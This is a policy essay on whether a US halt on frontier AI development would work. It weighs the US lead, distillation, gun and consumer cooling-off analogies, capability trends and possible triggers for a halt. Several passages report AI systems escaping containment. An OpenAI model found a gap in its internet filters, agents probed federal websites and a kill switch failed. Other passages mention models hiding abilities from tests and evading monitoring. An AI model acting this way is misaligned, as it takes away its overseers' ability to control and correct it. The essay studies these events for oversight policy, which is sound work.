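Closed models have only a short lead over open-weight models on general tests of ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lead by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of each leading open-weight model. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grew by a day every day after that, so the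 size of the gap depends a good deal on when it is measured.

Open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January on Epoch AI's own index. The gap is longer in cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was about six to seven months behind the closed frontier. They cautioned that some scores rest on only a few tests. The Institute for Progress estimated in August, from historical trends, that Chinese and open-weight models were around eight months behind.

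Part of the difference may come from the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true lead longer than he measured.

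All of these estimates measure how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands now. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that this differs from the time the follower will need to reach the leader. Forecasting that time requires assumptions about computing power and talent. The simplest assumption is that followers advance as fast as the leaders did over the same stretch. The last column below uses it to estimate how much of the lead would remain after a US-only halt of 80 days, the length of a strike injunction, if American developers made no progress during the halt.

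| Estimate | Lead before the halt | Lead after 80 days |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka: general benchmarks, December 2026 | 93 days | about 2 weeks |
| Epoch AI: general index, average since January 2026 | 4 months | about 6 weeks |
| Mantell and Stewart: cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | about 3½ to 4½ months |
| Institute for Progress: historical trends, August 2026 | 8 months | a little over 5 months |

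The United States would still be ahead on day 80 under all of these estimates, though only barely under the first. The FRONTIER Act's two orders could together last 135 days, which is longer than two of the four leads. Each halt would also use up some of the lead, so a renewal, or another halt a year later, would start with whatever remained.

Opponents expect that whoever leads will have more influence over safety standards and more time to prepare defences. An American halt that put a less careful developer in front could therefore leave the world less safe than no halt. Supporters can reply that the loss of the American lead is partly reversible. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States could speed up again if China were about to pull ahead, and that China might slow down too, because it also wants AI development to go safely. The Chinese government has not committed to slowing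 down, so it would be unwise to rely on this.

### Would the work move abroad?

Little AI development could leave the country during a halt of a few months, though opponents sometimes warn that it would. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent to China. A company can't ship its data centres overseas in 80 days, and even the fastest new one took about four months to build.

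A developer can rent advanced chips in other countries. The White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on Nvidia's most advanced chips through cloud services in Thailand. The Institute for Progress notes that American developers also use large amounts of computing power abroad, so a US law would have to cover American companies' activities worldwide. Over several years, founders could set up new companies elsewhere, and others could structure their work to avoid the law, as some merging companies seem to have done with the reporting threshold for mergers.

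Relocation is therefore a weak objection to a short halt and a fairly strong one to a long national moratorium. Both also face the objection that, even if no developer relocated, customers could switch to foreign ones in an afternoon, as the five senators feared after the Fable 5 order.

### Do followers depend on the leaders?

The most important reply is that a US halt would slow the followers too. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. It thinks much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model millions of requests and trains its own model to answer the same way. This takes far less computing power than discovering those abilities from scratch.

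Chinese developers certainly use the output of American models to train their own. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and describes increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reports two alleged operations of more than 3.4 million exchanges by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax, both Chinese companies. Both operations targeted skills such as coding and the use of software tools.

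People disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese developers. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls it essential to the rise of Chinese models, especially for step-by-step reasoning, which is expensive to develop. The Institute for Progress reports a US industry estimate that stopping distillation could add about seven months to the American lead, nearly doubling it. The companies behind that estimate, however, want the government's help against their competitors.

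*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation (training on a frontier model's output) gives a developer a very good start on reasoning but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. If so, cutting off access to American models would not slow China much. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, offers K3.1 Pro as evidence. After American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, Chinese laboratories released no flagship models for over two months, which many people took as proof that they had depended on distillation. Then Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October. Moonshot attributes the earlier K3's jump in ability to its own architecture.

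The evidence from one model is inconclusive. Moonshot could have collected the outputs it needed before the defences improved, or found a way past them, and the quiet months are about as consistent with the opposite theory. Computing power also limits what distillation can do. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and the Institute for Progress argues that a small model learns less from a much larger one. Distillation probably matters a good deal, but estimating that China would need a full year to catch up without it involves more guesswork than measuring the past gap.

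Distillation is also a weak argument for a short halt, because followers could keep learning from existing models if American companies stopped training but kept selling them. A developer three months behind would have better answers to copy until it caught up, at about the time an 80-day halt would end. Followers' dependence on American models would therefore protect the lead more in a long halt than in a short one. Withdrawing the existing models would protect the lead sooner, but every customer would lose access to them.

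The Institute for Progress thinks a well-resourced state could already steal a leading company's model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Such a theft would immediately erase the American lead, however fast the company had been moving. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests that slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead at the most dangerous levels of ability than racing would. That seems plausible, provided companies used the time to improve security.

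### The jump after a halt

The leap in ability that Alaga and Schuett feared after a pause is also an argument against pausing. Chipmakers would keep making chips and researchers would keep having ideas during the halt, so society might face several advances in quick succession once it ended, with less time to adjust to each. The AI Futures Project, which supports pacing, shares the worry and calls the unused computing power "dry tinder".

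The size of the stockpile depends mostly on the length of the halt. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total stock grew at the same rate, it would be about a fifth larger after 80 days, two and a half times as large after a year, and roughly a hundred times as large after five years. A hundredfold increase in computing power, released all at once, might be transformative, but an increase of a fifth would not be.

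Those figures assume that companies keep buying chips during a halt. In a long halt they would have less reason to buy them, unless customers' demand for existing models grew fast enough to replace the demand from training. Researchers would still have new ideas, but they couldn't test them at full scale, so they would need some time after the halt to find out which ones work. A jump in capabilities after the halt would therefore probably bring developers back towards where they would have been without it, but no further. The halt would still have delayed development, though by less than its full length.

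Under the lasting limits that the AI Futures Project proposes, companies could not put all their computing power into training on the first day after a halt. The group considers the computing power stockpiled during a halt a bigger problem for an international agreement, which could last for years, and has proposed what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction" in case such an agreement collapses. A US-only halt would probably be too short for companies to stockpile nearly as much.

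### Measures worth taking anyway

The Institute for Progress's response to "Pacing the Frontier" offers probably the most careful alternative to a halt. It takes seriously the laboratory employees' claim that AI may soon automate AI research, and the risks that could follow, such as engineered viruses and models that escape control. But it argues that the evidence is too uncertain to justify slowing down yet. Fist and Khan, who wrote a shorter version for the Noahpinion blog, call slowing AI "a drastic step" given its potential benefits.

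The institute proposes five tests for any policy adopted now. A policy should target only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should impose little burden, or be useful for other reasons, even if automated research never becomes dangerous. It should not systematically disadvantage the more careful companies and countries, and it should not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. A US-only halt would have particular difficulty meeting the fourth test, because it would stop American developers but no one else.

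Its 23 recommendations are meant to pass. Congress would give CAISI at least $84 million a year and place CAISI staff inside AI companies. The government would use frontier models to find and fix security holes in widely used software, and require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. These would be good ideas even if AI stopped improving, since hackers and dangerous viruses already exist.

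The institute also wants much more research on verification, meaning ways for one country or company to check how another is using its chips. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on this. Without better tools, the institute warns, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing, because governments could check only crude limits, such as whether a data centre is switched off.

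The institute also wants to extend the American lead, but mostly by means other than training stronger models faster, including tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation and better protection of model weights. It thinks the lead could grow to more than two years in the best case. An 80-day halt would then use up at most about a tenth of the lead, so these measures, if they worked, would remove much of the strongest objection to a halt.

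The programme is weakest if danger arrives before the preparations are finished, because none of its 23 recommendations would let an official order a developer to stop. The institute wants CAISI to write guidelines in advance on the levels of risk at which companies should move resources away from automated research, but it does not ask anyone to commit to following them. In an emergency, officials would have to improvise, as they did with Fable 5.

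Events have also moved quickly since August. The institute expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of the year, but Fasano and colleagues thought comparable models had arrived by September. In August, Epoch AI's measurements showed no recent acceleration in AI progress, which was one of the institute's reasons for uncertainty. By November, Bogaart and colleagues had reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend. This weakens the case for assuming there will be plenty of time to prepare, although one score does not prove that AI research is speeding itself up.

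## Whether delay by itself changes what people decide

Supporters of an emergency order or a short automatic halt must believe that a few weeks of delay are worth having. People who would keep a halt in place until rules are ready care more about the work done in that time, and many opponents expect companies to do exactly what they had planned once a halt ends.

A pause could work in three ways. It could calm someone who is about to decide in haste, so that they no longer want to go ahead. It could also give a reviewer time to learn something, or give other people time to prepare for what comes next. Calming is the only one that requires nothing but time, and the best evidence on it comes from handgun purchases.

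### Handgun waiting periods

Handgun waiting periods typically make buyers wait two to seven days before taking the gun home. Supporters reason that rage and suicidal impulses often pass quickly. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) tested this using every change to state waiting periods between 1970 and 2014. Forty-four states, counting the District of Columbia, had a waiting period at some point in those years.

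They used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose gun homicides fell by 20 percent in a state after it adopted a waiting period, but by only 5 percent over the same years in states that changed nothing. The method credits the waiting period with roughly the difference. In simplified form, their model was:

log(death rate) = state effect + year effect + β × (waiting period) + γ × + other factors

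The state effect covers lasting differences between states, and the year effect covers anything that changed nationwide. The other factors include poverty, alcohol consumption and age. β measures the effect of the waiting period. The separate term for background checks matters because a wait also gives the police time to look up the buyer. Without that term, β would combine the effect of the buyer calming down with the effect of the police check.

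Luca and colleagues found that waiting periods cut gun homicides by about 17 percent, or 36 a year in an average state, and gun suicides by 7 to 11 percent. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, so people apparently did not switch to other weapons.

States choose when to pass such laws, and may be changing in other ways at the same time. The federal Brady Act partly avoids this problem because it forced new waiting periods on 19 states. From February 1994 to November 1998, it required background checks on handguns bought from licensed dealers, with a five-day wait to allow time for them. The other states already had waiting periods or could check buyers instantly. Looking only at the 1990s, Luca and colleagues again found a 17 percent fall in gun homicides, and a 6 percent fall in gun suicides.

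Those five days were meant to allow time for the background check. When an instant national check replaced them in 1998, many states dropped their waiting periods because the reviewer no longer needed the time. If Luca and colleagues are right, the delay had been saving lives independently of the check.

### How firm the gun evidence is

The 17 percent figure is less secure than the agreement between the two estimates suggests. Luca and colleagues classified 16 states differently from an earlier study of the Brady Act, and they credit this for their clearer homicide result. Their corrections look careful, but a finding that depends on how they classified 16 states is somewhat fragile. Their suicide result does not hold up when they allow each state its own long-run trend.

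Reviewers have become more favourable over time. Public Health Law Research describes a 2005 review of seven studies that found too little evidence to judge. By 2020 the research organisation RAND saw "moderate evidence" that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides (*Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information*, 2020). The latest edition of its review, which RAND (2026) says draws on 207 studies of gun laws of all kinds, kept that rating. But *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that RAND found only limited evidence of a fall in gun homicides, the outcome for which Luca and colleagues report their most striking result. It is odd that the evidence is stronger for total homicides, since a handgun law should mostly affect gun homicides. RAND researchers Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024), in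 *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, estimated the effects of six types of gun law, including waiting periods, and called the effects of individual policies "often small and uncertain".

Later studies mostly associate waiting periods with fewer suicides but disagree on the size of the reduction. *Gun Control Laws Linked To Lower Firearm Suicide Rates* (2026) describes a study that associated waiting periods with a 13 percent lower rate of gun suicide. Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S*, used county records from 1959 to 2019 and found a 12 percent fall after states adopted a waiting period. In a draft by Compta and Hadah (2025), the overall fall was not statistically significant.

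The newer paper's findings also warrant caution. After states repealed their waiting periods, gun suicides rose by 4.5 percent, but suicides by other methods rose by 12.6 percent. Repealing a delay on guns can't easily explain the rise in other methods, so something else was probably changing in those states. Hadah and colleagues acknowledge that states often pass several gun laws together, and that their estimate may partly reflect the combined effect of those laws.

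The most persuasive evidence that delay itself matters is geographic. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* summarises a 2025 study by Arnold and Priestley, who found that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by about 5 percent. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period. People closer to such a state lived under the same laws as the rest of their own state but could drive there to buy a gun sooner. Other state policies would not obviously produce that pattern.

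Together, these studies make it likely that a delay of a few days prevents some deaths, though probably fewer than the largest estimates. The delay also covers only the start of the period of risk. *Handgun Ownership and Suicide in California* (Studdert, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that the risk of gun suicide peaked immediately after someone first acquired a handgun, but that 52 percent of gun suicides among owners happened more than a year later.

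A modest calming effect can justify a handgun waiting period because the wait is a small burden for most buyers. Opponents say it could leave a threatened person defenceless, but Giffords, a group that campaigns for gun control, cites an analysis of nearly a million first-time buyers in California which found that none of them, and nobody living with them, died by homicide during the 10-day wait. A halt in AI development would be a far greater burden, so a similar effect would not be enough to justify it.

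### The three-day right to cancel

Consumer law uses delay differently. In the 1960s, legislators worried about door-to-door sellers who talked people into buying encyclopedias or magazine subscriptions they didn't want. It is harder to get away from a seller in your living room than to walk out of a store. Since 1974, a Federal Trade Commission rule has given most people who buy at home three days to cancel, and many state laws give similar rights for other purchases, such as gym memberships.

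*Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern 2014) reviews surveys showing that hardly anyone cancels a purchase during a cooling-off period. In 1981, researchers questioned more than 1,400 consumers, and not one of those who had bought from a door-to-door seller or in a similar setting reported using the cooling-off rule. In a second survey that year, executives of direct-selling companies put cancellations within three days at 0.3 percent of contracts. In Sovern's own 2010 survey, 35 percent of businesses that gave customers a cancellation notice said nobody ever cancelled in time, and another 29 percent said fewer than 1 percent did.

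That last survey has obvious weaknesses. Sovern's team called 1,875 businesses, and only 200 agreed to answer. Most of those 200 were home improvement contractors, and none sold only door to door. But the survey's results agree with those of the other two.

A low number of cancellations doesn't prove the right to cancel is useless. Sovern told Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024) that sellers may have responded by offering better deals, giving buyers less reason to back out. Merger review has a similar hidden benefit because it discourages companies from proposing some deals. In 2014, however, Sovern thought cancellations were probably too rare to deter bad sellers. *Cooling off periods in franchise contracts* (Atwell, 2015) argues that these rights have survived because experts kept finding new reasons for them, not because they solved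 the original problem.

The simplest explanation for the difference between gun buyers and householders is that an impulse fades, while a mistaken but considered plan may not. Someone who wants a gun because of tonight's argument may not want it on Friday, but someone who has wrongly decided that a set of encyclopedias will get the children into college will probably still think so after the wait, because they will have learned nothing new about the encyclopedias. In the 1981 consumer survey, about 82 percent of buyers received the product only after their three days had run out. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (2014) reports Sovern's point that people often realise too late that they want to cancel.

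The two laws also treat inaction differently. A gun buyer who loses interest can leave the gun uncollected, but a householder must act to cancel a sale. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* reports research in which people with a cooling-off period did not change their minds, even when they considered the alternative better. About 30 percent responded, but only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. Reminders also seem to matter. In Sovern's survey, 53 percent of sellers who gave only written notice said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27 percent of those who also told buyers about the right in person. One seller avoided mentioning it because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation".

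### Which kind of decision a laboratory makes

Nobody appears to have studied how a compulsory delay changes an AI company's decisions, so the gun and consumer studies can only suggest what to look for.

A decision to train a frontier model looks much more like a considered plan than an impulse. The company has to secure chips, data centres and money long beforehand, and many people work on the plan. Its main reason to hurry is that a rival is close behind, and the rival will still be close when the halt ends, or closer if it is in a country without a halt. An executive who thinks the rival would be less careful with the technology may be wrong, but waiting 80 days would not reveal the mistake.

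On this view, competitive pressure does not fade with time as a mood does. Company leaders can be calm, fully understand the danger, and still conclude that their company would achieve nothing by stopping on its own.

However, people can make hasty decisions while carrying out a careful plan. A company might cut a test short because a competitor has announced a launch, or give an agent access to live systems because a deadline is near. A delay of a few days could matter a good deal in such cases, because tired engineers might raise an objection they had put aside. Unlike a handgun waiting period, a halt that stopped every leading company would also remove the reason for hurrying while it lasted. The employees who signed the July statement on pacing might find it easier to argue for caution if no rival could launch in the meantime.

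OpenAI's voluntary pauses in 2026 show that a laboratory can change course while competing with others. They are weak evidence that delay by itself calms decision-makers, though, because OpenAI paused after incidents that revealed problems and said it would resume only with more safeguards. The new information and the work on safeguards may be enough to explain the change.

The argument that delay calms people therefore seems weak for the decision to build the next model, but stronger for particular steps such as a launch or the first use of a model on live systems. Those steps call for a wait of days, which is closer to a handgun waiting period than to an industry-wide halt. A legislature could also borrow the default that applies to gun buyers, so that work would restart only after the company's directors had seen the latest test results and voted to go ahead. Most boards would probably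 vote yes, but anyone with doubts would have a formal occasion to express them.

Officials can be hasty too, as the Commerce Department may have been with Fable 5. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order expires early unless the official makes a new written finding. With that rule, delay might calm officials as well as the company.

### Work that would have to happen during a pause

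If time alone is unlikely to change a laboratory's main decisions, most of the value of a longer pause must come from reviewing and preparing. Older laws provide for some work during the wait. Merger officials can use a second request to demand documents, and the drilling moratorium ended once officials had two new safety rules. Mediators work throughout the 80 days of a strike injunction, although the parties have settled only about half the disputes.

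Under federal gun law, a dealer may usually complete a sale if the FBI has not finished its background check within three business days. Giffords says that more than 3,500 people a year who are legally barred from having guns get them this way. Florida and Colorado instead make people who buy a gun from a dealer wait three days or until the check is complete, whichever is later.

For an AI pause to produce more than delay, a legislature would have to provide for tests, access, staff and a report, at a minimum, and name a body to choose the tests. That body should choose tests that address the question that caused the halt, such as whether a model can get out of its sandbox or whether a new safeguard resists attack. If no particular incident prompted the pause, the body would have to publish a list of what it wants to learn, or the reviewers could spend the whole period deciding where to start.

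The reviewers would need access to the unreleased model, the logs of its actions and the people who trained it. The law would also have to exempt testing from the halt, because no one could find out what was wrong with a model that was switched off completely, and the developer couldn't test a fix if all training were banned. Officials or outside evaluators, not the developer alone, should decide which runs are exempt.

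Somebody has to hire the reviewers before the halt begins, because an agency that starts recruiting on the first day would probably still be interviewing candidates weeks later. Congress could fund permanent staff at CAISI or keep outside teams on contract, but either option means paying experts in years when no halt occurs.

The report should be due early enough before the halt ends for the company to answer it and for officials to act on it. It would have to include the test results, the questions the reviewers could not settle, and their recommendation to lift, narrow or extend the halt. A public version would let outsiders judge whether the delay did more good than harm, which nobody can do for the 18 days without Fable 5.

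Most of the people who have to prepare during a halt work outside the AI developer. A hospital cannot fix a flaw in its software if the only people who know about it are evaluators bound to secrecy. The law would therefore have to require an agency to warn software makers and operators of vital services during the halt, and authorize it to share enough detail for them to act. The agency could then count how many of the flaws they had fixed, which would measure progress better than the number of days that had passed.

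## Which trigger and what length would fit the speed of AI development

Congress chose 30 days for mergers and 80 for strikes in industries that hardly change in that time. Steel mills, for example, made the same steel in November 1959 as in July. An AI developer may have a noticeably better model after 80 days, so a halt of that length could harm it far more than it harmed a steelmaker. An 80-day review might also end after the developer had moved on to something else.

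### How far AI moves in 80 days

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how fast they improve. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to the models. A model has a one-hour "time horizon" if it succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. If that trend continues, the growth over any period is:

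growth factor = 2^(days/110)

With a doubling time of 110 days, the growth factor over 80 days is 2^(80/110), or about 1.7. METR's earlier estimates of the doubling time, from January, were longer, at about 131 days for models released since 2023 and about 196 days over the whole record (METR, 2026). The table shows how much the choice of doubling time matters.

| Period | Where it comes from | Doubling in 110 days | Doubling in 131 days | Doubling in 196 days |
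|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Merger wait, first drug trial, voluntary AI review | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 80 days | Strike injunction | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 135 days | Both FRONTIER Act orders in full | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | The 2023 open letter | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 18 months | Wait before most of the SAFE AI Act takes effect | about 30 | 18 | 7 |

If the horizon grew from 27 hours at the rate of the November trend, it would reach about 33 hours after 30 days and 45 hours after 80 days. After 18 months it would be around 850 hours, or five months of full-time work.

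The meaning of these factors depends on what the law stops. If it stopped all progress at a company, the factor would measure the improvement postponed. If it only delayed a release, the developer could keep working, and the factor would roughly measure how far its newest model had moved past the one under review. A gap of 1.2 is tolerable because tests of the older model would still reveal a good deal about the newer one, but after 18 months they would reveal very little.

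Periods measured in days therefore suit AI better than one might expect, but the steps before and after them are slow. President Eisenhower let the steel strike run for 86 days before appointing a board, and a similar delay would allow as much AI progress as the injunction itself. The government took more than three years to write its policy on gain-of-function research. At the November rate, model horizons would double about ten times in that period, a thousandfold increase. If a bill took 18 months to take effect, its rules would apply to models with horizons about 30 times as long as those it was written for, unless the regulator could keep revising the rules.

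### How far to trust the trend

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR treats the human time for each task as known, although some of these times are based on a few attempts or a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for that uncertainty in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. A 10 percent error would hardly change the 80-day factor, but it would put the 18-month factor between 23 and 46. The horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people.

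Equal multiples of task length may not represent equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Today's best models are well past that range, and beyond it Fithian found a fairly steady relationship between task length and difficulty, so this is more of a problem for interpreting past progress than for planning an 80-day halt.

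A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of METR's measure with data OpenAI and Google have published on their internal AI use. At an 80 percent success rate, one projection put the frontier time horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1. That was 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Comparing like models still leaves gaps of 33 and 41 times. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

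Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, and a few months is a short time to measure growth. But the general point is plausible. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and laboratories can easily train for these skills. If other abilities grow more slowly, the factors in the table are too high, and a halt of any length sacrifices less and prevents less.

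The trend could also speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure how much AI is already helping to build AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the doubling time halved to 55 days, the growth factor would rise to 2.7 over 80 days and to about 1,000 over 18 months.

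Finally, the formula assumes that a halt stops everything, but research continues during a halt on training. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) accepts that a developer could catch up quickly once the halt ends, but still favours limits because it considers a delay worthwhile unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. An 80-day halt on training would therefore postpone 1.7-fold growth, or perhaps only part of it.

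### What should start the halt

Legislators could tie a pause to computing power, a measured capability, a reported incident or an official's judgment. Some of these triggers can take effect much earlier than others.

| Trigger | Earliest moment it can work | How it misses a danger | How it raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Before or during training | A better method produces a dangerous model with less computation | A large run produces a harmless model |
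| Measured capability | When someone tests the model | Nobody tests for the ability, or the model hides it | A noisy result lands on the wrong side of the line |
| Reported incident | After something has gone wrong | The developer doesn't notice or doesn't report it | A minor lapse meets the definition |
| Official's judgment | At any time | The official hesitates | The official is hasty or has a grudge |

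A trigger based on computing power can act early, but a common threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Some were trained with far fewer operations. This information comes from a December 2026 statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, summarized in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress and expected AI to find more of them.

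By Anthropic's figures, the emergency power in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which applies from the same threshold, would not reach most of the models that Anthropic, a leading developer, released in the year Congress was considering the bill. Those figures include reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training, so they don't omit a large part of the work. The bill might still cover the very largest models. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that "most" leaves room for the Mythos and Fable models to have exceeded the threshold. backslashN is more pessimistic about international agreements, because clusters too small for inspectors to monitor may soon be large enough to train something dangerous.

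According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. That claim is hard to assess, because laboratories usually keep their compute figures secret and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic doesn't know its rivals' figures. Anthropic had supported the same threshold in California's law as a starting point, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵, even though it expects the change to affect its own models more than those of most competitors.

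Lowering the threshold by a factor of ten would help for a while. At the rate of improvement Scher and colleagues assume, better methods would cancel out the whole reduction in about two years, so someone would have to keep lowering the threshold.

How low to set the computation threshold depends on what it is used for. In the FRONTIER Act, it determines which developers an official may act against, so setting it too low mostly means more paperwork. In the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, it determines which training runs are illegal, so setting it too low stops harmless work. Anthropic's disclosure is a strong argument for lowering a threshold like the FRONTIER Act's, but a weaker one for using computation to trigger a halt, because it shows that computation is only loosely connected to ability.

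**Measured capability.** In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure based on pretraining loss, an intermediate option between measuring computation and testing for dangerous abilities. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Researchers often convert the loss to perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words.

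Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. This is an automatic halt with a release condition, although developers would adopt it themselves.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's loss curve, but listed three drawbacks. The first is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. It also reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker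 model first.

Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make the number look worse without weakening the model. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to every word containing that letter. The model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick but might disagree with the developer about subtler ones, such as a change in how the model divides text into pieces.

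The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues add that reinforcement learning alone may be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. They would still support the limit if a reasonable third party judged it, because developers could improve a poor standard later.

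Kaplan would track the finished model's overall ability, its capacity to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants to track how much of the development work AI does and whether monitoring is improving. These measures seem more closely tied to the danger than loss is. But outsiders cannot observe any of them without access to the company, and people could still dispute what counts as "the share of research that AI performs".

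A time horizon would also make a poor trigger, because the estimates are too uncertain. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had required a halt at 24 hours, nobody could have said whether the model had reached it. ErnestScribbler's possible error of 2.3 times equals about 130 days of progress at the November rate, so the halt could begin four months early or late. Developers approaching the threshold might also hurry to finish what they were doing (the magnet effect).

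An incident is much better evidence than a test score because something has actually happened, but it comes late. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice its agents' activity on the internet in July. A law that halted work after every report would also give developers a reason not to look very hard for incidents. Requiring prompt reports of near misses, and making the penalty for concealment much worse than the halt, would reduce that incentive.

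An official can respond to a danger that nobody thought to measure, but relying on officials' judgment has led to both President Biden's refusal to act in 2024 and the Commerce Department's hurried order over Fable 5. The four triggers can be combined. The amount of computation used could determine which developers must report, an incident or a failed test could start a short halt, and an official could then have to justify extending it.

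### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on August 18, 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. The pause covered only some reinforcement learning, and OpenAI decided in advance that it would last two weeks. Any changes OpenAI made during that time did not prevent another escape in September.

OpenAI went further in the second pause, stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days, from September 20 to October 1. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says that OpenAI's incident report ties the pause to an internal research model that found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet. Early reports had connected the pause with a separate incident, in which agents probed federal websites. TechSpot also reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed, which is a concern for any law that would rely on one.

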